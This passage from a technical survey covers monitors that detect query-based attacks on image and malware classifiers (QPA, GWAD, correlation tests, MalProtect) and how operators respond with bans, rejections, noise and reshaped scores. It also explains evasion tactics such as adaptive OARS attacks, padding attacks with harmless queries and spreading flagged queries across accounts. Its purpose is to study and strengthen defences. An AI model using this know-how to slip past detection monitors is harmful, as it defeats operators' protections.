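Digital watermarking researchers had already faced a similar problem, since the watermark-removal attacks mentioned earlier also rely on repeated queries. Some therefore gave watermark detectors a memory and looked for queries that lie along a straight line or unusually close to the decision boundary. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) drew the parallel in *Forgotten Siblings* and showed that watermarking defences can also hinder attempts to copy a machine-learning model.

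A bisection is easy to recognise because its queries lie on a straight line. If an attacker queries blends with 50%, 75% and then 62.5% dog, each change is in exactly the same direction as the last or exactly the opposite one. Three unrelated photographs almost never lie on one line.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attack with Frequency Mixup* (2022) proposed a boundary test for image classifiers. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, a query counts as near the boundary if the classifier's two highest scores for it are almost equal, and the monitor flags an account that sends many such queries. If 5% of a customer's ordinary photographs had nearly tied scores, a set of fifty would contain two or three near ties on average, whereas almost all of HopSkipJump's later queries would be near ties.

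*Enhancing Stateful Detection* (Lee, Fang and Chang) argues that this test may come too late, because an attacker whose queries are near the boundary is close to success and could finish from another account or on a substitute model. The objection is reasonable for attacks that use scores, which usually start well inside the original class, but it is weaker for label-only attacks. HopSkipJump reaches the boundary in its opening bisection, and Park and colleagues found that it spends 96% of its queries estimating directions, which it does right beside the boundary. The test could therefore flag it long before the altered picture resembles the original. The test would also flag some honest customers, such as one who sends many photographs of wolves and huskies that the model can barely tell apart.

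### Linking each query to its closest predecessor

*Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents QPA, a monitor that represents each query as a point and links it to the earlier query it most resembles. The link's weight is the similarity between the two queries, measured as the share of hashes they have in common. QPA leaves a query unlinked if its highest similarity to any earlier query falls below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the operator loads about 1,000 harmless pictures in advance and takes the 90th percentile of the similarities between them.

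Each new query adds at most one link, so the links never form a loop and every connected group is a tree. During an attack, random samples around a picture mostly attach to that picture rather than to each other, because their directions from it are nearly perpendicular, which puts two samples about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the picture. When the attack moves, the next samples spread around the new position. Harmless pictures form small, irregular groups or none at all. In one comparison, 84% of harmless queries had no link.

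Suppose an attack sends a picture A, seven samples around it, a new position B and seven samples around B. Each sample has a similarity of 0.6 to its centre, and B has a similarity of 0.5 to A. PIHA, with the threshold of 0.8 used in these tests, would flag none of them. QPA adds up the weights in the tree:

14 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 8.9

It uses the sum rather than the average because an adaptive attacker can lower each similarity but still has to send many queries. Now suppose there are nine harmless groups, with sums of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and five zeros. QPA applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the largest value in a set is an outlier:

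G = (largest sum − mean) / standard deviation

The ten sums have a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 2.78, so G is 7.89 / 2.78 = 2.84. This is above 2.41, the critical value for ten sums at the 1% significance level QPA uses, so the attack tree is an outlier. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) QPA then repeats the test without that tree. The largest remaining sum gives a G of 1.6, which is below the critical value for nine sums, so the test stops.

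A harmless video could fail the same test. If a video has 16 frames and each frame after the first has a similarity of 0.6 to the one before, the frames form a chain whose similarities sum to 9.0. The monitor's second stage, a graph classifier, has to distinguish this chain from the attack by shape. It redraws each link as a point and joins two points if their original links shared a query. In the attack tree, eight links meet at A and eight at B, with the link between A and B included in both groups. Each group produces 28 joins, for a total of 56. The chain produces 14, because each link meets only its neighbours. A small neural network learns from examples to separate the two kinds of graph.

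When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed this stage in tests with HopSkipJump, the monitor flagged an average of 5.29% of harmless queries, compared with almost none when the stage was included.

### QPA's results

In traffic where 1% of the queries came from unmodified attacks, QPA flagged 96% of the attack queries and 0.04% of the harmless ones. It took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack. If attack queries made up only 0.01% of the traffic and these rates stayed the same, fewer than one in five flagged queries would come from an attack.

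Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran OARS, the adaptive attack of Feng and colleagues, which uses a monitor's rejections to learn how similar its queries can be. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over OARS versions of six attacks:

| Pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60.0% | not tested | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 85.0% | 8.2% |
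| ImageNet | 69.2% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Celebrity portraits | 89.5% | 92.8% | 3.2% |
| Reported average | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

PIHA's average leaves out the digit collection because its feature extractor works only on colour images. On the other three collections, the averages are 83.5% for Blacklight, 87.7% for PIHA and 3.8% for QPA, so the omission makes little difference to QPA's lead.

On ImageNet, the OARS version of NES succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries, 97% of which went undetected. QPA stopped the same attack because the sum for the tree kept growing, even though each query's similarity to its closest predecessor stayed below the usual threshold. After 614 attempts, the attack could no longer find a direction that QPA would accept.

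QPA did worst on CIFAR-10, where the OARS versions of Square Attack and QEBA succeeded on 20% and 18% of the images. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes need fewer than ten queries. QPA classifies only trees of more than 15 queries, since smaller ones have too little structure. The wait for enough queries would also matter against DPAttack, which averaged about 20 queries on commercial services.

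An attacker could also do better than the 4.08% average. OARS was designed for monitors with a similarity threshold, and it adjusts the distance and direction of its queries rather than the shape of the tree. The 0.04% false positive rate comes from a different experiment, which used unmodified attacks.

In the face-video test described earlier, QPA flagged 0.23% of the frames, compared with 31.7% for Blacklight. Some of this improvement may come from the face-video test itself, because Grubbs's test detects groups that stand out from the rest. If the store holds 1,000 single pictures and 100 equally long videos, G for each video is about 3.2, below the critical value of 4.3, so none stands out. A single video among 1,000 single pictures would have a G of over 30. An operator with few video customers could therefore see more false alarms, unless the graph classifier recognises the frames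 as harmless.

Like Blacklight, QPA has to clear its records regularly, and it does so every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who stops at each detection and waits for the next reset would need 333 days. They divide 6,721 queries, the average length of an attack, by the 20.2 queries QPA takes to detect one. Difficult attacks dominate this average. On CIFAR-10, SurFree needed only 167 queries and QPA took 45 to detect it, so the same calculation gives about four days.

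### The angle between successive changes

Park and colleagues measure the direction of each change instead of its size. For three consecutive queries, their monitor GWAD (Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection) computes

delta similarity = cosine of the angle between (x₂ − x₁) and (x₃ − x₂)

The value is 1 if the second change continues in the direction of the first, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. Many attacks produce characteristic values because random changes to a large picture are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length.

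Suppose HopSkipJump is attacking a picture made of three numbers and samples the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) around its current position. The changes from each point to the next are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives −1, and each change has length √2, so the cosine is −1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5.

NES queries each direction and then its opposite, so three consecutive queries might be (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The changes between them are (−2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the cosine of the angle between those changes is −2 / (2 × √2), or about −0.71. Doubling the distance between the queries doubles the lengths of the changes but doesn't alter the angles, so wider spacing doesn't hide the pattern. HopSkipJump's bisections add cosines near 1 and −1 because their queries lie along straight lines, which watermarking researchers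 also looked for.

Unrelated photographs also have an average delta similarity of about −0.5, since the calculation for HopSkipJump applies to any three independent pictures of similar contrast. Park and colleagues measured an average of −0.49 on CIFAR-10. Photographs share broad patterns and differ in contrast, so their values varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, compared with a theoretical value of about 0.014 for random noise in 3,072 numbers. A single value is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 values, which a small neural network classifies as harmless or as one of six attacks.

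GWAD detected at least 99.4% of the samples from these six attacks and all of the samples from QEBA and SurFree, which it was not trained on. It sometimes misidentified the attack, but this matters less to an operator than missing one. A network trained on CIFAR-10 attacks also worked on ImageNet, because the angles depend more on the attack method than on the image.

The false positive rates below are shares of harmless queries:

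| Harmless queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet pictures | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from the air | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

The last row shows that video remains a problem for GWAD. A fixed camera pointed at an unchanging scene could be even harder to handle. If its frames differ only by random sensor noise, they are random samples around one picture, and their delta similarities will cluster tightly around −0.5, as HopSkipJump's do.

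The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and its version of Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time. This fits the theory, because OARS mainly makes queries less similar to each other and GWAD doesn't measure similarity.

GWAD compares only consecutive queries, so it is much more vulnerable to harmless queries sent between the attack queries. Park and colleagues found that it detected every attack when there were 1.5 harmless queries per attack query, about 80% when there were two, and at most 0.12% when there were ten. The Sign-Opt attack normally needed 2,221 queries, so adding ten harmless queries for each would bring the total to about 24,400. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the cost would rise from about $5 to $59.

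The same problem arises when GWAD monitors a whole service, even if the attacker doesn't add harmless queries, because other customers' queries arrive between those of the attack. The operator has to run GWAD on each account separately or sort the queries first. An extended version, GWAD+, sorts them by reducing each picture to a 32-by-32 image of its edges and comparing it with the last 100. Only queries that resemble a recent one go on to the angle test. This raised the detection rate to more than 99% when there were ten harmless queries for each attack query. But GWAD+ again depends on a similarity threshold, and its reported tests don't include OARS.

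Filling a window of 256 angles takes 258 queries, and many current attacks finish before then. Park and colleagues report in their supplement that 16 angles were enough to detect all HopSkipJump samples and 99.4% of those from another attack, Sign-Flip. They give no false positive rates for the shorter windows, and a histogram of 16 values is more likely than one of 256 to look unusual by chance.

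### Correlation in the model's scores

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection*, Lee, Fang and Chang use the model's scores to decide whether a group of similar queries is an attack. The operator can see these scores even if the service returns only labels, so the method also applies to attackers with label-only access.

The first phase finds similar queries much as Blacklight does, but it rounds pixel values more coarsely, to steps of 80 instead of 50. The rounding is also partly random. Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker can keep Blacklight's quick comparison from matching two similar pictures, and the randomness is meant to make this harder.

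Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second phase lists each query's score, in order, for the class predicted for the first query. During an attack, the scores should drift as the attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of harmless pictures, including video frames, to be independent of each other.

They check this with the Ljung–Box test for *serial correlation*, which means that values depend on earlier values in the same series. For scores p₁ to pₙ with mean p̄, the correlation at lag k is

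rₖ = sum of (pₜ − p̄)(pₜ₋ₖ − p̄) / sum of (pₜ − p̄)²

The top sum runs from t = k + 1 to n, and the bottom one covers all n scores. The test combines the first h lags:

Q = n(n + 2) × (r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + rₕ²/(n − h))

If the scores are uncorrelated, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. The monitor flags the group if a Q at least this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. The paper does not state how many lags it uses.

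Suppose 15 scores fall in equal steps from 0.70 to 0.56, and use a single lag. Then r₁ is 0.8 and

Q = 15 × 17 × 0.8² / 14 = 11.7

Such a value would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 sequences, so the monitor flags the group. If the same 15 scores are in random order, r₁ averages about −0.07, which gives a Q of 0.08, and the monitor passes the group.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on five attacks, inserting the first 50 queries of each attack sequence into a mixture of ordinary pictures and camera stills. The table gives average rates per query:

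| Monitor | CIFAR-10: true positives | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: true positives | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper's description of this test defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, and the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to attacks. Rates defined this way would always add up to 100%, but the reported rates don't. The paper's general introduction to the experiments gives the usual definitions, in which the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that the monitor flags and the true positive rate is the share of attack queries that it flags. The results are more consistent with these definitions.

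If a detector received 7,000 harmless queries and 1,000 attack queries and flagged all the attack queries, a false positive rate of 6% would mean 420 false alarms under the usual definition and 64 under the printed one.

In the experiment described earlier for Blacklight, which used whole sequences of 50 queries, the two-phase method flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones on each of the two datasets. This 0% false positive rate is per sequence, so it can't be compared directly with the 6% rate per query.

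### Are the scores of harmless video uncorrelated?

The per-query test can't resolve this question, because Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills but kept the attack queries in order. Shuffling removes almost all serial correlation, as the example with 15 scores shows, so it made the harmless stills fit the method's assumption about them.

The experiment with successive stills is fairer, and its result supports the method, though it is slightly too good. A test with a 2.5% threshold should flag about five of 200 sequences even if their scores are uncorrelated, but the 200 sequences of noisy copies and camera stills on each dataset produced no flags. The chance of seeing no flags on one dataset is about 0.6%. Perhaps the first phase stopped many of these sequences, in which case they provide little evidence about the correlation test.

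Scores from real video are probably correlated too. If a cat slowly walks out of the picture, its score falls from frame to frame, and the test gives the same result as it would for an attack with those scores. Nightfall or a slowly turning camera could have the same effect. The camera stills came from a 2005 paper by Chan and Vasconcelos on "auto-regressive visual processes", videos in which each frame depends statistically on earlier ones. This doesn't prove that the classifier's scores were correlated, but it makes their independence doubtful. The noisy copies are a much easier case, since the researchers added independent noise to each one.

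The assumption about attacks doesn't always hold either, because HopSkipJump doesn't adapt its queries within a batch. The method still detected every HopSkipJump sequence, perhaps because the first 50 queries include a bisection, during which the scores change systematically. NES, which also works in batches, was not among the five attacks.

### Results that other researchers have checked

The figures for QPA, GWAD and the two-phase method all come from the teams that designed these monitors. Each team compared its monitor with Blacklight, and two also included PIHA. None tested either of the other two new monitors, so there is no sound basis for ranking the three.

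Their results do provide independent tests of the older monitors. The teams behind QPA and GWAD both used the public code for OARS, and their success rates on CIFAR-10 agree closely:

| OARS version of | Blacklight, QPA team | Blacklight, GWAD team | PIHA, QPA team | PIHA, GWAD team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 98% | 83% | 82% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 75% | 76% | 71% |
| QEBA | 98% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
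| Square Attack | 93% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues' OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas the QPA team reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same attacks. The attacks also failed against the first phase of the two-phase method, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But their attacks are too weak a test to support that conclusion, because they couldn't beat Blacklight even though the QPA team's did so easily. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues' attacks succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time and never against the two-phase method. This is better evidence, although it rests on only 20 images.

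## Bans, rejections and altered answers

A monitor's flag stops an attack only when the operator acts on it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* names rejecting the query and banning the account as the usual responses. An operator can also slow the account's queries, ask a person to investigate, or make every answer less useful to an attacker's search without trying to identify who is attacking.

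### Bans and rejections

A ban blocks all further queries from the account, so it can work even with a detector that flags only a small share of an attack's queries, such as the 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues. But a single false alarm cuts an honest customer off from the whole service. Li and colleagues give this as a reason not to use bans with Blacklight.

Rejecting a query withholds only one answer, whether the sender is an honest customer or an attacker. Rejection therefore needs high query coverage to hinder an attack much. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 answers, and the queries that the monitor misses are as useful as the others. The attacker has to send about 1,020 queries if the monitor rejects 2% of them, 2,000 if it rejects 50%, and 50,000 if it rejects 98%.

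Feng and colleagues explain that rejection also suits a store shared across accounts, like Blacklight's, because opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker avoid collisions. If such a system banned accounts instead, a customer could lose theirs for uploading a picture that resembles a stranger's.

Such accidents may be rare for ordinary photographs. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran Blacklight on 117,577 photographs of landmarks and found no collisions. They did not test video or repeated uploads, which cause most of these accidents.

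The same paper shows how well a ban could work against an attacker with only one account. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack 100 times on a CIFAR-10 classifier and ended each attempt at the first detection. Without a monitor, every attempt succeeded, after 63 queries on average. With Blacklight, 24 succeeded, and 13 did when the classifier was also adversarially trained. But this version of Blacklight stored only the last 50 queries, and attackers who sent enough harmless queries to push their attack queries out of storage succeeded almost every time.

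### Sending the case to a person

A reviewer can use information that the queries don't contain, such as whether the customer is a developer testing a product. The main drawback of review is the time it takes. In the earlier example with 100,000 customers, 10 attackers and a false positive rate of 1% per customer, the monitor flags about 1,010 accounts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 168 hours.

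An attacker who can send 1,800 queries a minute could finish before the review is complete, so the operator can slow flagged accounts down in the meantime. At one query a minute, an attack that still needs 1,000 queries takes almost 17 hours. An honest customer who is flagged still gets service, but slowly. Eykholt and colleagues compare this kind of response to a login page that temporarily locks an account and raises an alert after too many wrong passwords. They argue that detection is worthwhile even if it only delays an attack, because the operator gains time to respond.

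### What a response reveals

When a monitor rejects a query immediately, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. If the monitor applies the same rule every time, it has a boundary between the queries it accepts and those it rejects, and an attacker can learn about that boundary from its responses, just as they learn about the classifier's. This is the general reason the OARS attacks described earlier succeed so often against monitors with a fixed similarity threshold.

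The operator can't postpone a rejection without giving the attacker the answer. AdvQDet instead returns the stored answer to the earlier matching query, which is less obvious than a rejection, at least when the service returns only labels. If the service returns scores, identical scores for two different pictures would reveal the match.

Li and colleagues also considered sending misleading answers to suspected attackers, perhaps to help identify them. They decided against it partly because the operator would have to avoid returning any valid answers to a real attack. Honest customers flagged by mistake would also get wrong answers without knowing it.

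A ban is easier to delay. Chen and colleagues suggest closing the account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the detection. They also calculate how many bits of information a ban can reveal, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an account can send about a million queries and the ban can come after any of them, its timing can reveal up to 20 bits. If the operator closes accounts only when the query count reaches a power of two, there are 21 possible times, and the timing can reveal at most 4.4 bits.

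When closing times are powers of two, the delay may let an account send up to twice as many queries before it closes, so the attacker may need only half as many accounts. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider closing times that are 10% apart. A ban then reveals at most 6.7 bits, and their strongest attack needs at least 88 accounts instead of 97. Even with immediate bans, they expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the secret similarity encoder.

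### Less detail for everyone

An operator can avoid having to decide who is attacking by making every answer less useful to a search. The simplest way is to round the scores. In the earlier example, the scores for six nearly identical cat pictures ranged from 0.697 to 0.702. Rounding to two decimal places makes them all 0.70, which hides the differences from the attacker. Few customers would miss the third decimal place, but the attacker can respond by spacing the queries further apart.

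Returning only the label removes more information, but some customers need the scores to pick out doubtful cases. Hiding the scores also protects less than it once did, because recent label-only attacks require few queries.

### Why noise hurts a search more than a customer

*Random input noise* alters each picture slightly before the model classifies it. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), the model receives x + νv instead of the original picture x, where v is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and ν (nu) sets the strength of the noise. The noise has to leave most labels unchanged while disturbing the small differences that an attacker's search measures.

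The earlier finite-difference example, in which losses of −0.498 and −0.502 at points 0.02 apart gave a slope of 0.2, shows how it can do both. Suppose noise now shifts each loss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. The label changes only if the loss rises above zero, which is 100 standard deviations away. But the error in the slope has a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.35

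This is larger than the slope, so the attacker gets the wrong sign about 29% of the time. The noise has such a large effect because the attacker subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the difference by a small one.

Noise can also disturb attacks that see only labels. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that these attacks usually query near the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat, a query lies 0.001 beyond it, and ν is 0.01. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the label, and its standard deviation is also 0.01. The attacker then gets the correct label 54% of the time. The same noise would almost never change the label of an ordinary photograph at a distance of 1 from the boundary.

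An attacker can weaken this defence by averaging repeated measurements. Measuring the slope 50 times reduces the error by a factor of √50, from 0.35 to 0.05, which is small enough to show the slope's sign reliably. That takes 100 queries instead of two. Doubling the noise makes the attacker send four times as many queries for the same precision, but it also changes more labels for honest customers.

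An operator could add the same noise each time a picture is repeated. This would stop an attacker from averaging out the noise with exact copies, but not with slightly different ones. Either way, averaging requires many near-duplicates, so noise could make an attack easier for a similarity monitor to catch.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A service can also change the scores after classification without changing the label. The 2022 defence Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) does this to make an attack's successful steps look unsuccessful. Its simplest version uses the margin between the two highest raw scores, which can exceed 1 because softmax has not yet been applied. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each interval. With τ = 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. When an attack lowers the true margin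 from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises, so the attack discards the step.

A consistently wrong signal is still informative because an attacker who suspects the reversal can invert it. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches, but the signal within each stretch is still wrong in only one direction.

*Dashed Line Defense*, published in February 2026, tries to avoid this weakness by breaking the intervals into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. Within the lowest interval, from 0 to 6, the tested version reports a true margin L as

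- 1.8 + 0.7L in the first, third, fifth strip and so on
- 1.8 − 0.3L in the strips between them

Each strip is 0.12 wide. Four neighbouring strips give these results:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 3.18 | 4.03 |
| 3.06 | 0.88 |
| 2.94 | 3.86 |
| 2.82 | 0.95 |

When an attack lowers the true margin from 3.18 to 3.06, the reported value drops sharply, so the attack keeps the change. It then gets stuck, because every smaller positive margin produces a higher reported value, above 0.88. It can continue only if a single step takes the true margin below zero, which changes the label. Reversing the search doesn't help much either, because the two rules move in opposite directions.

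The choice of rule depends only on the true margin, so the same picture always gets the same answer. The paper also analyses a random version but advises against it, because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared and then tell them apart. If the two values are equally likely, seeing both takes three queries on average, although the paper gives five.

### How well the reshaped scores hold up

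The tests used the same pictures, perturbation limit and cap of 2,500 queries as the paper's results for undefended networks, given earlier. The researchers also tried three modified versions of the attack, which sometimes reverse direction or accept apparently worse pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a WideResNet-50 still labelled correctly:

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging of the four versions |
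|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, simple version | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| AAA, later version | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

On the other two networks, Dashed Line Defense kept at least 66.3% and 81.4% of the labels correct, again more than the other defences.

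In the worst case, the defended model kept 60.9% of its labels correct. The same version of the attack, which accepts many apparently worse pictures, left 58.1% of an undefended model's labels correct, so the defence added less than three percentage points. Most of its benefit came from forcing the attacker to use a less efficient search, which might succeed more often with a larger query budget. With an L2 limit of 10 and 1,500 queries, the defended and undefended models differed by about one point or less on all three networks.

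The paper also proves an upper bound on the ordinary attack's chance of success against the random version. If each step changes the true margin by less than ε and the first rule applies with probability p, this chance is at most p raised to the power ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋. For τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048, but the measured success rate on WideResNet-50 was about 30%. The theorem assumes that the original picture has a margin of at least τ and that the attack takes small steps, whereas Square Attack begins by changing the whole picture.

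The defence leaves honest customers' labels unchanged but can make their scores very misleading, because the reported margin can differ from the true one by up to τ. Suppose only two classes have noticeable scores. For a true margin of 5.82, or 99.7% confidence, the defence reports almost the same value. For a true margin of 5.94, it reports 0.02, or about 50% confidence. A customer who has a person check every picture below 90% confidence would therefore send the second picture for checking but not the first, although their true margins are nearly equal. A smaller τ reduces both the distortion and the protection.

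Dashed Line Defense has no effect on attackers who use only the labels. Any defense that reshapes scores has the same limit, because an attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack such as DPAttack.

### When some queries cost more

An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter pays more for some queries than for others. If the filter accepts a query, the platform simply posts the picture. If the filter catches it, the attacker may lose the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure cost as

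total cost = all queries × basic price + flagged queries × penalty

A *flagged query* here is one that the classifier itself labels as forbidden. It need not resemble any earlier query.

One study found that at least half of the queries in existing label-only attacks were flagged. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach an L2 distance of 10 on ImageNet, and 953 of them received the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. Bisection produces many flagged queries because about half of its tests fall on the forbidden side of the boundary. It needs about ten queries to locate the boundary among 1,000 positions, and about five of them are flagged. A search that approaches from the permitted side crosses the boundary only once, but it may need hundreds of queries.

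Debenedetti and colleagues used this trade-off to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Under an L∞ limit, their version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. The L2 attacks were much less practical, since they needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that these attacks give no weight to unflagged queries. Their example is an attack on the social network X with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries. If X suspends an account after 10 violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opened a new account whenever one reached its limit would need about 400 accounts for the unflagged queries. An attacker with only 10 accounts would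 need about six weeks.

The framework by Salmani and colleagues accepts any ratio between the penalties for queries on the two sides of the decision boundary. It shifts the search towards the side with the lower penalty, but only as far as that ratio justifies. When the penalties are equal, its line search becomes an ordinary bisection. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings.

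### A comparison in dollars

The table shows how much the price of an account matters, assuming that queries cost $1.50 per 1,000, an account costs $5, and the platform closes an account after seven flagged queries. The first two rows use Debenedetti and colleagues' results for a commercial detector of sexual images. The last two use their results for a ResNet-50, and the final row is calculated from the changes they report in flagged and unflagged queries. "Stealthy" is their name for the modified attacks.

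| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts | Cost of queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 | $0.34 | $125 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 | $0.47 | $60 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 137 | $2.63 | $688 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | 1.13 million | 611 | 88 | $1,701 | $2,141 |

The modified RayS attack costs about half as much as the original and remains cheaper as long as an account costs more than about one cent. The modified HopSkipJump attack costs three times as much as the original and becomes cheaper only if an account costs more than about $35. More expensive accounts therefore raise the price of every attack in the table, but they also encourage attackers to replace flagged queries with unflagged ones, which a limit on ordinary queries makes harder.

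These calculations count a flagged query only as a loss to the attacker, but it also gives the operator evidence. Eykholt and colleagues object that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This is a strong objection if one account sends them all, but in the example above, the modified RayS attack spreads 79 flagged queries over 12 accounts, with at most seven from each. An operator who counts violations separately for each account would see 12 minor offenders. To recognise a single attack, the operator would have to notice that the accounts were all submitting versions of the same picture.

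## Monitoring queries to malware detectors and language models

An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, but programs and text change in discrete steps. A program either requests permission to read text messages or it doesn't, and there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. Changes must also preserve what the attacker needs, so a malicious program must still do its damage and a reworded request must still ask for the same thing.

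Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two programs or two texts. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed, because adding "not" reverses the meaning and a good paraphrase can replace almost every word without altering it. Many image monitors rely only on how close queries are to each other, but monitors for programs and text therefore can't.

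### A stateful detector for malware

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) monitors queries to malware classifiers that represent each program as a list of ones and zeros. A 1 means the program has a certain feature, such as a call to a system function, a permission or a network address. The lists cover between 10,000 and 58,975 features, depending on the dataset.

The L∞ distance is useless here because it equals 1 for any two lists that differ. Rashid and Such use the L0 distance, which counts the features that differ. This can also mislead, because a program can carry features that it never uses. Suppose a malicious program has 50 features, and a later version keeps them and adds 60 more, so the L0 distance between the two is 60. If two programs in the training data differ in 40 features on average, the two versions look less alike than an average pair. But they share 50 features, and if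 two training programs share only 20 on average, one version probably came from the other.

MalProtect therefore scores both properties:

distance score = (average distance − smallest distance) / average distance

sharing score = (largest number shared − average number shared) / average number shared

The averages come from the training data, and the other values come from comparing the new query with every stored one. If the earlier version is the closest stored program by both measures, the distance score is (40 − 60) / 40 = −0.5, which looks harmless, but the sharing score is (50 − 20) / 20 = 1.5, which looks suspicious.

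Two more scores measure whether the program has unusually many features compared with the training data and with recent queries. The last two use an autoencoder, here a network that compresses a list and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar lists badly, so a large error suggests an unusual program. A small model trained on more than 1,000 labelled examples combines the six scores into a decision.

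The store holds the last 10,000 queries from all users. When MalProtect detects an attack, it returns "malware", the same answer the classifier gives for any program it classifies as malicious. Neither an attacker nor an honest developer whose program sets off a false alarm can easily tell which of the two produced the answer.

The table shows how often attacks evaded detection when the attacker had the classifier's training data but saw only labels. The figures without a monitor are peak rates, and those with MalProtect are for its best case, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

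| Programs | No monitor | L0 distance only | PRADA | 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| Windows, SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Android, DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

MalProtect detected these attacks after about six queries on the first two collections and two on the third. Early detection matters more here than for most image attacks, because 100 queries or fewer were usually enough to evade the classifiers. The autoencoder's error relative to the training data influenced MalProtect's decisions most, and the similarity scores mattered less. The comparison somewhat favours MalProtect, because the 2019 detector had to run without its similarity encoder, which works only on images.

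Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew the whole design and found no significant increase in evasion, but they tried only one such strategy, on the two Android collections. All their attacks altered feature lists rather than real programs. The rules they used to keep the programs working come from earlier research, in which just over 60% of the altered programs ran as expected. Some of the evasions they counted might therefore correspond to broken programs.

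The false positive rate, here the share of harmless programs labelled as malware, stayed close to the rate for the classifier alone, while PRADA's was high on nearly every collection. But attack queries made up 10% to 90% of the traffic in this test, far more than most scanners would receive.

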